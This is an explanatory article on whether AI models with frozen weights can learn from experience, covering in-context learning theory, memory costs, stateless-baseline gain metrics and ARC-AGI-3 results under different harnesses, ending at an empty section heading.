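# Frozen Weights and Learning from Experience: Can Current AI Models Learn from Experiments Without Retraining?

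## What it means for a model with fixed weights to learn

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers normally stop changing them when they release a model, and a model whose weights stay the same while people use it is called a frozen model.

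This matters most for agents, programs in which a model works towards a goal by running commands, searching or operating other software. An agent may spend an hour finding out by trial and error how an unfamiliar system behaves. If its model is frozen, that hour doesn't change the weights, and the findings are lost when the session ends unless they are saved as text the model can read again.

Can a frozen model learn from its own experiments well enough to improve its later work? Can greater scale (larger models, longer inputs, more computation) close any remaining gap, or do developers need new designs whose weights keep changing in use? In *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, researchers disagree about whether scale is enough.

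### Weights, context and the key-value cache

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides training into three stages, all of which change the weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of books, websites and papers. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average of −log P(actual next token | text before it), which is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning does the same with instructions and good responses to them. Alignment then uses people's preferences to steer the model's answers.

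Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the weights without changing them. The context differs from one run to the next. It consists of all the text and other input available to the model when it produces its next output. An agent's context typically includes its instructions, the task, its earlier steps and whatever its tools returned.

Reprocessing the whole context for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so software keeps intermediate results. For each token, the network's attention layers (the parts that relate a token to those before it) compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the network uses to find and draw on that token when processing later ones. Later text never changes a token's key and value, so the software can store them in a key-value cache and compute only the newest token's entries at each step, as Hugging Face's *Caching*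 explains for programmers.

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the size of the cache in bytes as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes each, needs 320 KiB for every token, or about 40 GiB for one request of 128,000 tokens. Keeping all past experience in context therefore takes more and more memory as that experience accumulates. Servers used to free this memory as soon as a request ended, but many now keep it and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. Reuse saves computation but adds no knowledge, because the frozen model could compute everything in the cache again from the text.

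### Why a released model stays fixed

The most obvious reason to keep a model's weights fixed is that retraining a large model on updated data is too expensive to do often, as Chen and colleagues point out. Training only on the new material is cheaper, but it causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network's performance on earlier tasks falls sharply as it trains on new ones. The field of continual learning tries to avoid this, so that a system can improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping what it learned before.

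Another worry is that malicious users could teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback altered its weights. Transformer adds that well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training too.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that every update also requires a new evaluation and safety cycle. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that the loss of certification does more than computing time to stop deployed models from learning. A released model's benchmark reports, integration tests and red-team reviews (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) all apply to its exact weights. Both groups have a remedy to offer, since Tablan and colleagues work for a company that makes memory software, and Liu and colleagues propose a way to update a model without altering its released file. Their point about checking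 still holds, because even an update that caused no forgetting would leave the operator with a model that nobody had tested.

### Four ways to do better after release

People who speak of models "improving in use" may mean any of four things:

1. more thinking on one problem, which researchers call test-time compute: longer reasoning, or more attempts from which the system picks the best;
2. tools and retrieval, such as a calculator, a search engine or a library of documents;
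3. experience carried forward as text, either in the context itself or in notes that a memory system (software around the frozen model) stores, edits and retrieves;
4. weight updates, in which a system trains some or all of the model's weights on what happened after deployment.

Which of these count as learning depends on the definition. A standard definition by Tom Mitchell, which appears in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, is that a program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. This definition doesn't mention weights. Transformer takes the narrower view that learning is, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights, so a frozen model cannot learn at all. But this view settles by definition what ought to be an empirical question. We can measure whether an agent works better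 in its tenth hour than in its first, and the answer matters to whoever uses the agent, wherever the improvement is stored.

Under Mitchell's definition, carried-forward text and weight updates both count as learning when they improve later performance. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It reserves "test-time learning" for lasting or partly lasting changes to a system's state, which includes prompts and external memory as well as weights. It classifies extra computation, search and tool use as "test-time scaling", which typically leaves no lasting change in the system after it produces an answer.

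More reasoning can raise a model's score considerably, especially in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question, but it cannot supply a fact the model never had. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without any tools and varied how long they reasoned. One model, o4-mini, produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3–5% on one of the three question sets when it moved from low to medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain that if nothing in the question implies the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, further processing by a fixed model adds no information about it. The models date from 2025, but this argument applies to any fixed model.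 The conventions of an unfamiliar company's software are mostly facts of this kind, so an agent has to go and look for them.

Tools let a model with fixed weights look things up, but they do not alone make its next search any shorter. Tablan and colleagues ran an agent through 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, with a search tool over roughly 700 policy documents. Without memory, its success rate stayed flat across the four rounds. When the same agent could write notes after each conversation, knowing only whether it had succeeded, its overall success rate was 1.6 times that of the version without memory. The rounds repeated the same requests, so some of that gain may come from remembering particular solutions. The result without memory is more relevant here, because the agent had repeated access to every relevant document and still did not improve.

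Retrieval can be part of learning if the store changes because of what happened to the agent, as it does when the agent keeps its own notes. Thinking for longer can also overlap with learning. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries again has new evidence, and if that evidence improves the next attempt, the agent has learned something within a single problem. Niu and colleagues describe another overlap, in which systems use extra computation to reach a consensus answer and then train on it.

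Improvement through context is usually called in-context learning. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) describe it as picking up new patterns from examples in the prompt, without any weight update, even when those patterns were not in the training data. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any adaptation to a given context. The broader sense suits agents because their context is mostly their own attempts and the results.

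### Gain over a stateless baseline

A high score does not show that a system learned anything, since it may have been good from the start. The remedy is to run the same system twice on the same tasks. One run keeps its past experience. The other, the stateless baseline, has its memory wiped before each task, including any weights changed since the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark whose database task inspired the example below, define the gain on task *t* as

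gain(*t*) = score with past experience(*t*) − stateless score(*t*).

The difficulty of the task, the model's general ability, its tools and its thinking time are present in both runs, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. To compare tasks with different amounts of room for improvement, Asawa and colleagues also compute a normalised gain from the average scores:

normalised gain = (score with experience − stateless score) ÷ (maximum score − stateless score).

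A value of 1 means that experience brought the system all the way to the maximum, and 0 means that experience made no difference.

Suppose an agent answers questions about a shop's sales from an unfamiliar database, which stores some prices in cents and others in dollars without labelling which. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. With its memory wiped, the agent needs 12 queries, mostly to find the right tables and work out the units, and scores 1 − 12/15 = 0.2. With experience from earlier questions, it needs 3 and scores 0.8, a gain of 0.6. The largest possible gain over the stateless score of 0.2 is 0.8, so the normalised gain is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

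The four kinds of improvement would look quite different here. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the agent has | Queries, memory wiped | Queries, with experience | Score with experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking on each question | 9 | 9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A manual for the database | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Its own notes from earlier questions | 12 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weights trained on earlier questions | 12 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

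Longer thinking helps an agent plan its queries, but on every new question it must rediscover that electronics prices are in cents. A manual that states the unit helps as much as experience from the first question on, but this isn't learning, because the fortieth question takes as many queries as the first. An agent with notes writes the unit down once and reads it back on later questions. Weight updates could have the same effect without adding anything to the context, for instance by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed.

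The agent with the manual is as useful as the agent with notes, but it scores zero on gain. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk on the benchmark, therefore recommends reading gain together with the plain score and the cost. The tasks must also share something worth discovering. Asawa's counterexample is a series of competition mathematics problems, where solving one gives no particular reason to expect help with the next. If the tasks are identical, however, an agent can produce a gain just by storing the answer. Normalised gain also becomes erratic near the maximum score. A system that moves from 0.95 to a perfect score has a normalised gain of 1, even though the improvement could easily be luck.

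Gain can also be negative. Suppose that after twenty questions the shop converts every price to dollars. This is concept drift, a change in the environment that makes some earlier knowledge false. An agent that follows its old note will divide by 100, report a total a hundred times too small and score 0, while the version with no memory would have scored 0.2. A good learner deletes only the line about dividing by 100, because the table names in its notes are still correct.

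### Two readings of "without retraining"

Learning "without retraining" can mean that no weights change at all, or only that the developer does not run new training. An agent that keeps notes qualifies in both senses. An agent that trains a small adapter on its own experience every night qualifies only in the second. A company that collects user transcripts and trains next year's model on them qualifies in neither. Niu and colleagues also treat this last case separately, because the improvement comes from a separate offline process and the system in use does not get better.

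*In-Cell Learning* shows how much the two conditions can differ. Many released models store rounded weights, so each stored value corresponds to a small range of exact values. Liu and colleagues train the running model's weights but keep each one within its range. Rounding the trained weights reproduces the released file bit for bit, even though they now encode new facts. The developer has not retrained the model, but it behaves differently, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original safety and quality checks still cover it.

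So evidence that notes fail at some kind of learning would count heavily against frozen models, but would leave open whether a deployed system could manage it by updating itself. Claims about scale need similar care. A larger model might need only 6 queries on the shop's database with its memory wiped, and still need 3 with experience. Its final score would be the same 0.8 as before, but its gain would drop from 0.6 to 0.2 and its normalised gain from 0.75 to 0.5. The shop would benefit because the larger model explores better and has less to learn, but this would not show that scale improves learning from experience. Evidence for that would be larger models achieving more of the improvement that their own stateless scores leave possible.

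## Theory of learning with fixed weights

A network whose weights never change can still learn if something else inside it changes. The argument for this predates large language models. A learning rule is a function that takes the current weights and a new example and returns improved weights. Neural networks can approximate a wide range of functions, so one network could compute another network's learning rule. It would hold the other network's weights as signals passing between its neurons, combine them with each new example and feed the improved values back into itself. Its own weights would encode the learning rule and could stay fixed.

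N. E. Cotter and P. R. Conwell published the idea that a network can learn without changing its weights in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990). *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (Younger and Redd, 2010) states the theorem they proved a year later. For any network that learns by changing its weights, together with its learning algorithm, there is an equivalent fixed-weight network that can learn everything the original can. The fixed network must be recurrent, meaning that some of its signals loop back as later input. The proof establishes that such a network exists but gives no method for finding its weights. The fixed network is usually larger than the original because it must also contain the learning algorithm.

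Younger and Redd built such networks because changing weights was slow on their hardware, which multiplied signals by shining lasers through a sheet. The sheet's grey levels served as the weights, and changing them takes milliseconds, while light crosses the sheet almost instantly. One of their networks, with 29 neurons and 100 connections, learned functions of the form *y* = *s*(*Wx*), where *s* is a fixed S-shaped curve and *W* is a hidden number between −4 and 4. The network learned *W* from example pairs and feedback on its errors, and stored it in a circulating signal. This took 13 steps on average, about as long as ordinary training with changing weights. Another network could learn any of 14 two-input logic functions, such as AND or NOR, depending on the feedback it received.

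Younger and Redd joined the parts of these networks by hand, which they describe as slow and prone to error. Nobody could build a large model that way. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses training instead. Developers train a model on a long series of small tasks, each consisting of a few examples and a test question. Because every task is new, memorising old answers doesn't help, and the model can improve only by getting better at using the examples. Training changes the weights slowly, while within each task the model's internal signals adapt quickly to the examples. Language models are trained in a loosely similar way, since the earlier part of a document often helps to predict the rest.

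### One gradient step in one attention layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives one example of what an instilled learning procedure might look like inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It presents weights that make a single simplified attention layer do the same thing as one step of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, and the equivalence is easy to check by hand.

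Suppose the context contains two examples, in which the input (1, 0) has the output 2 and the input (0, 1) has the output 3. The task is to predict the output for (1, 1) using a linear model whose prediction is *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

Gradient descent starts from *w* = (0, 0) and measures the error on the examples by

*L*(*w*) = ½ Σ (*w*·*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

The gradient points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and it equals Σ (*w*·*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*. At the starting point, this is −2(1, 0) − 3(0, 1) = (−2, −3). A step of size 1 in the opposite direction gives *w* = (2, 3), and the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 + 3 = 5.

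The attention layer never computes *w*. It receives each example as one token, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3), and the question as (1, 1, 0), with a zero where the answer belongs. Its weights are set so that a token's key is its first two numbers and its value is the third. The question's first two numbers serve as its query, the list that the layer compares with the keys. The layer multiplies each key by the query to get a score, then adds up the values weighted by their scores:

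- (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, and 1 × 2 = 2;
- (0, 1)·(1, 1) = 1, and 1 × 3 = 3;
- the output is 2 + 3 = 5.

The two routes agree for any examples, because

Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ*·*x*) = (Σ *yᵢxᵢ*)·*x*.

The left side is the attention layer's output. The right side is the prediction after one gradient step of size 1 from zero weights. If the outputs in the context were 7 and −1 instead, the same layer would answer 6, with no change to its weights. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples where the formula above adds it up, so in their units the step size here would be 2.)

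This layer is simpler than standard attention because it uses its scores directly. Standard attention first applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. With softmax, the two equal scores would each become one half, and the layer would return 2.5. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small models with softmax and other standard parts, the models still behaved much like gradient descent but matched it less closely.

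In the simplified setting, training does find suitable weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random linear tasks with ten examples each. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost matched those of one gradient step of the best size. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-made ones did not reduce accuracy. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, any weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out exactly one such gradient step.

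However, a model that takes only one step can predict badly. Suppose we add a third example, (1, 1) with output 5, which follows from the first two. A step of size 1 now gives *w* = (7, 8) and predicts 15 for (1, 1), because the redundant example is counted as new evidence. A step of size ⅓ gets (1, 1) right but predicts 2.33 for (1, 0) instead of 2. After five steps of that size, the prediction is 2.07. In a transformer, further steps need further layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with five layers did better than five plain gradient steps, because the models had also learned to correct for overlap between the inputs. The number of layers still limits how many corrections can build on one another in a single pass through the network.

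### The Bayesian account

Another explanation, which Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma proposed in 2022, is that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Training exposes a model to text from many hidden sources, such as languages, genres and tasks. The examples in a new context are evidence about which source they come from, and the model's prediction combines that evidence with what was common in training.

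The same two examples show the difference this makes. Suppose the hidden weights *w* in the training tasks followed a standard normal distribution, so that values near zero were the most common, and the outputs carried random noise with variance σ². Ridge regression then gives the best estimate of *w*, which for the two examples is *w* = (2, 3)/(1 + σ²). Without noise, the prediction for (1, 1) is again 5. With a noise variance of 0.25, it is 4, because part of the weights' apparent size is probably due to noise.

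This is compatible with the gradient account. Mahankali and colleagues show that the training loss of their one-layer model equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the layer's implied *w* and the Bayesian estimate. Training therefore moves the layer towards the Bayesian estimate. Computing that estimate exactly requires inverting a matrix, which one linear attention layer cannot do, and the closest it can get is a gradient step.

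They also replaced the linear tasks with ones whose outputs came from a random neural network. The best possible layer still performed a gradient step for a linear model, because its design prevented it from using the richer pattern. A frozen learner is limited both by the tasks it trained on and by the functions its architecture can compute.

### Context as a temporary weight change

Dherin and colleagues describe the effect of context in a way that doesn't depend on linear attention. In a transformer, an attention layer usually passes its result to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a*(*x*) be the attention layer's output for a token *x* on its own, and *a*(*C*, *x*) its output when the context *C* is present. They ask what change to *W* would make up for deleting the context, and the smallest such change is

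Δ*W* = *W*(*a*(*C*, *x*) − *a*(*x*)) *a*(*x*)ᵀ ÷ ‖*a*(*x*)‖².

This is a rank-1 matrix, that is, one column of numbers multiplied by one row. LoRA adapters also use low-rank matrices, to save space. For example, let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and suppose that the context changes the attention output for some token from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The formula gives a Δ*W* with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Without the context, the patched matrix *W* + Δ*W* turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), the same output that *W* gives with the context.

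The formula shows that updating the weights would give the same result as the calculation the model performs, but the model does not update its weights when it runs. The formula also needs a new patch for every token. If the context turns another token's (0, 1) into (3, 1), the patch above does not work, because it leaves (0, 1) unchanged. In general, no single change to the weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a context. Dherin and colleagues approximated that effect in a single-layer model trained on linear regression by fitting one patch to as many as 100 queries. The more queries they used, the better the patch worked on queries it had not been fitted to.

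The equivalence alone is weak evidence of learning, because it holds for any prompt and any weights. Even random characters given to an untrained network amount to a weight change. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that they can write the updates as gradient descent partly because any series of additions can take that form. Their experiments offer more support. In small transformers trained on linear regression, the implied updates and actual fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions.

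### From toy models to language models

Most of this evidence comes from toy models. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only part of a complex process, and they limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. The proofs by Mahankali and colleagues cover a single attention layer without softmax. The algebra of Dherin and colleagues applies to full-sized transformers, but they checked it numerically and compared it with fine-tuning only in models trained on regression.

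For full language models, the strongest evidence concerns behaviour. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let agents attempt the same task several times with a record of their earlier attempts in the context. On 749 software tasks, a frozen model succeeded 76.4% of the time with this record and 5.3% without it. On six text adventure games, its average score rose from 18.5 to 45.6. The record for each software task included a successful attempt, so much of the improvement on those tasks may come from reusing a known repair. Even so, the results show that a frozen model can make good use of a long and messy history of its own actions, though they don't establish whether anything like gradient descent happens inside it.

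### What it costs to keep experience in the context

A model's maximum context length limits how much experience it can learn from in context, because the experience has to fit there. In Gou and colleagues' experiments, the record of one task was typically more than 80,000 tokens long, so a context of a million tokens would hold about a dozen records.

Memory is the other constraint. The model described earlier, with 80 layers and two bytes per number, needs 320 KiB of key-value cache per token, or about 328 GB for a million tokens. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at the same precision, and all users can share the weights, but each user's history needs its own cache. Storing each number in one byte would halve the cache, and using fewer key-value heads would shrink it further, but it would still grow with every token. Gou and colleagues' largest set of experience contained 61.7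 million tokens, which would fill about 20 TB in this layout. Each new token also takes more computation as the history grows, because standard attention compares it with every earlier token. Fast-weight designs avoid this growth by writing the past into a store of fixed size, but they risk losing some of it.

A model that keeps every example in its context still needs a way to determine which ones to rely on. Suppose the input 1 used to give the output 2 but, after a change in the environment, gives 4. With both examples in its context, the simplified attention layer adds the two outputs and predicts 6 for the input 1. Softmax attention with equal scores would predict 3, the average. A learner that updates its weights after each example does better here. With a step size of 1, its prediction rises from 0 to 2 after the first example. That is 2 too low for the second example, so the next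 update raises it to 4. This works because the second error is measured after the learner has updated on the first example, while the attention layer processes both examples at once, from the same starting point. A deeper model may well learn to rely more on recent evidence, but having the examples in context doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* by Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) treats this conflict as part of a wider problem, the stability–plasticity dilemma. An agent has to learn from new experience without losing older knowledge that may still be useful. It can look stable by replaying all its past experience, but Meinert and colleagues point out that its storage, model capacity or computation then keeps growing. An agent with an ever-longer context has much the same problem. Updating the weights is not automatically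 better. A network can forget what it learned earlier, and if it trains for long enough on changing data, it can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

The context also lacks consolidation, the transfer of experience into lasting weights. Gou and colleagues note that the improvement disappears once the record of past attempts leaves the context. Even after using a note successfully a thousand times, the model is no better at the task without it. Saving the note prevents this loss, but the model must read it again each time. The patches of Dherin and colleagues suggest why consolidation requires more than copying. The implied weight change differs from one token to the next, so any lasting version has to be a fitted approximation.

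### Can training instil a general way of learning?

A frozen model can use only the learning procedures it acquired in training. This alone is a smaller handicap than it sounds, because ordinary training also relies on a fixed procedure. The code for gradient descent stays the same while it turns random weights into a language model. Younger and Redd's logic network had one built-in procedure and could learn 14 functions with it. How much a frozen model can learn depends on how general its procedures are and how far they can build on their own results.

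In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), Steven Byrnes doubts that learning with fixed weights can go very far. He imagines a transformer trained to predict each move of another program as that program learns the video game Breakout. The program starts from random weights and updates them as it improves over a million rounds of trial and error. The transformer's own weights are then frozen. Byrnes does not think the frozen transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves, to the point of playing in ways absent from its training, even if its context could hold every move. It would have to reproduce, in its internal signals alone, what millions of successive weight updates would have done to a different network, and he argues that the only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to run them.

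Byrnes doesn't claim this is impossible in principle. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would eventually find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer is limited to what a transformer can compute. He also accepts, citing von Oswald and colleagues, that in-context learning may imitate a small number of weight updates. He thinks future language models might match what a sealed group of human geniuses could work out in a minute, but not the new sciences the group would have built after a century.

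In a second thought experiment, a language model is trained on text from which all linear algebra has been removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that it could not build on the subject. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrices and matrix multiplication, and every sentence in the book depends on several ideas that are missing from the weights. A student's brain changes as she works through the book, so she reads chapter five differently once she has understood chapter two, whereas a frozen model starts each pass through its layers with the same weights. On this view, no textbook can teach the model a concept that takes more successive steps to understand than the model has layers.

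Readers of Byrnes's post replied that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, but the model can write down a conclusion reached in its last layer, and that text enters the first layer on the next pass. This restores the loop that Cotter and Conwell's theorem requires. One reader argued that the cache could then serve the same purpose as updated weights. The model might write an explanation of matrices suited to its own way of processing text, store a compact representation of the idea, and use it whenever eigenvectors come up. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, could strengthen this habit in a way that imitation might not.

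Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook, which the model must again make sense of from scratch in a single pass. This seems too strong as a general rule. In the shop database from the earlier example, a note that electronics prices are in cents is clear to a model that already knows what cents and prices are. Much of what an agent learns at work likewise consists of new facts about familiar concepts. Byrnes's argument is stronger when the concepts are new and depend on one another. The reader who defended the cache conceded that current models are bad at building representations of such concepts, but suggested that automating AI research may not require learning as deep as inventing linear algebra, because existing fields already supply most of the concepts.

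There is only limited evidence on how general an instilled procedure can be. Von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer models applied their gradient step to inputs outside their training range, but their accuracy fell quickly as the inputs grew. Gradient descent with the same step size failed in the same way. So training had instilled a real procedure, but with a step size that suited only the training tasks.

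The discussion of trial-and-error learning under Byrnes's post turned to models trained on the learning histories of other agents. One reader cited a graph from such a study as proof that the student model had surpassed its teacher. He later agreed that he had misread it, because the student had probably been trained on later and better play by the teacher than the graph showed. He also pointed to OmniRL, a model trained on randomly generated tasks, which adapts to unfamiliar tasks with its weights fixed but doesn't beat competent agents trained for those tasks. Another reader had built a small recurrent network that imitated a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It was trained on runs of 50 choices and kept learning up to the hundredth. This is a modest success on a very simple problem, and nobody reviewed the code, but it shows a frozen network learning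 over a longer run than any it was trained on.

Byrnes suggested a simple follow-up to the study with the misread graph, which is to end the training data well before the teacher stops improving and see whether the student keeps improving. He also notes that nobody has tried the linear algebra experiment. Theory can establish that a frozen network is able to run a learning algorithm, and how much memory and how many successive steps this takes. It can't predict which procedure a particular training run will produce, or how well that procedure will work in an environment the model has never seen.

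## Trial and error in unfamiliar environments

A game without instructions directly tests whether a frozen model can learn by experiment, because the player has to try things, work out the rules from what happens and use them to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released a set of such games in March 2026, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how its designers built and scored them. At release, the best models scored below 1%. By November, one model had reached 100%, though only with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

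### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and sees the result. Nothing happens between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

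Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves occasionally win it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also tried to keep players from learning how to solve one game by playing another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

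The score depends on the number of moves, not on how much the model thinks between them. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 to 5/15, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes every level but takes three times as many moves as the baseline on each scores only 11%.

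To set the baseline, the foundation recruited members of the public with no special training and had ten of them try each game for the first time. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept only games that at least two people finished, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. The baseline for each level also includes only people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI was defending its own low score at the time, but the estimate suggests that a score under 100% can still be better than the average person's.

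### Scores from March to November 2026

Official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. When the benchmark was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. By July, ARC Prize had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% and then Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference in scores to the harness.

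Later models have done better on both. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation announced in early December, when Claude Fable 5.2 held the Standard record with 81.2%.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
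| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list also gives 97.72% for Fable 5.2. It doesn't name the harness, but the figure is presumably from the Provider Adapter.

Not every recent model can do this. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 2.82% in October, nine days after Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few given examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model that is good at finding rules in given examples may still fail when it has to produce the examples by acting. We can't tell how much of these differences comes from memory handling without knowing which harness each model used.

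### What the two harnesses keep

OpenAI looked into the Standard harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly at the games. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces earlier material with a summary (compaction) instead of cutting it off. OpenAI tried both changes with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, and the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

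ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same effect at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helps a great deal with the Standard harness, probably because the model can use it to reconstruct what it worked out earlier. It hardly matters with the adapter, which leaves much less to reconstruct. Astra with the adapter's better memory and no extra reasoning scores 34 points higher than Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The score of 17.5% at low effort looks odd, since the model did better with no reasoning. This may be because a model that cannot think privately puts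 more of its working into its replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

The weights were the same in both columns and stayed fixed throughout, so frozen weights can't explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The gap comes from losing text that the model had already produced, and better software for managing the context closed it. The low Standard scores are therefore not proof that models need to update their weights to learn an unfamiliar game.

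The weights still matter. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but it scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones that Astra nearly completed. OpenAI's harness may have differed from ARC Prize's adapter in other ways, but the gap is large. The Standard results also rose from 0.50% to 81.2% between March and November, and most of that improvement must have come from the models, and therefore from training before release. In terms of the earlier theory, this training seems to have given the models better procedures for learning within an episode.

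ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI objects that nobody uses its models that way, because its products retain reasoning and use compaction. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings available to every customer, even though different settings make companies' models harder to compare.

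Chollet's distinction matters because a custom harness can include human insight about the games. In one test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A general memory feature contains no information about any game. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether a frozen model can learn within an episode. The Standard score measures the narrower skill of choosing what to write down when the model will forget everything else. It also remains the right basis for comparing Astra with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

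### Choosing what to try

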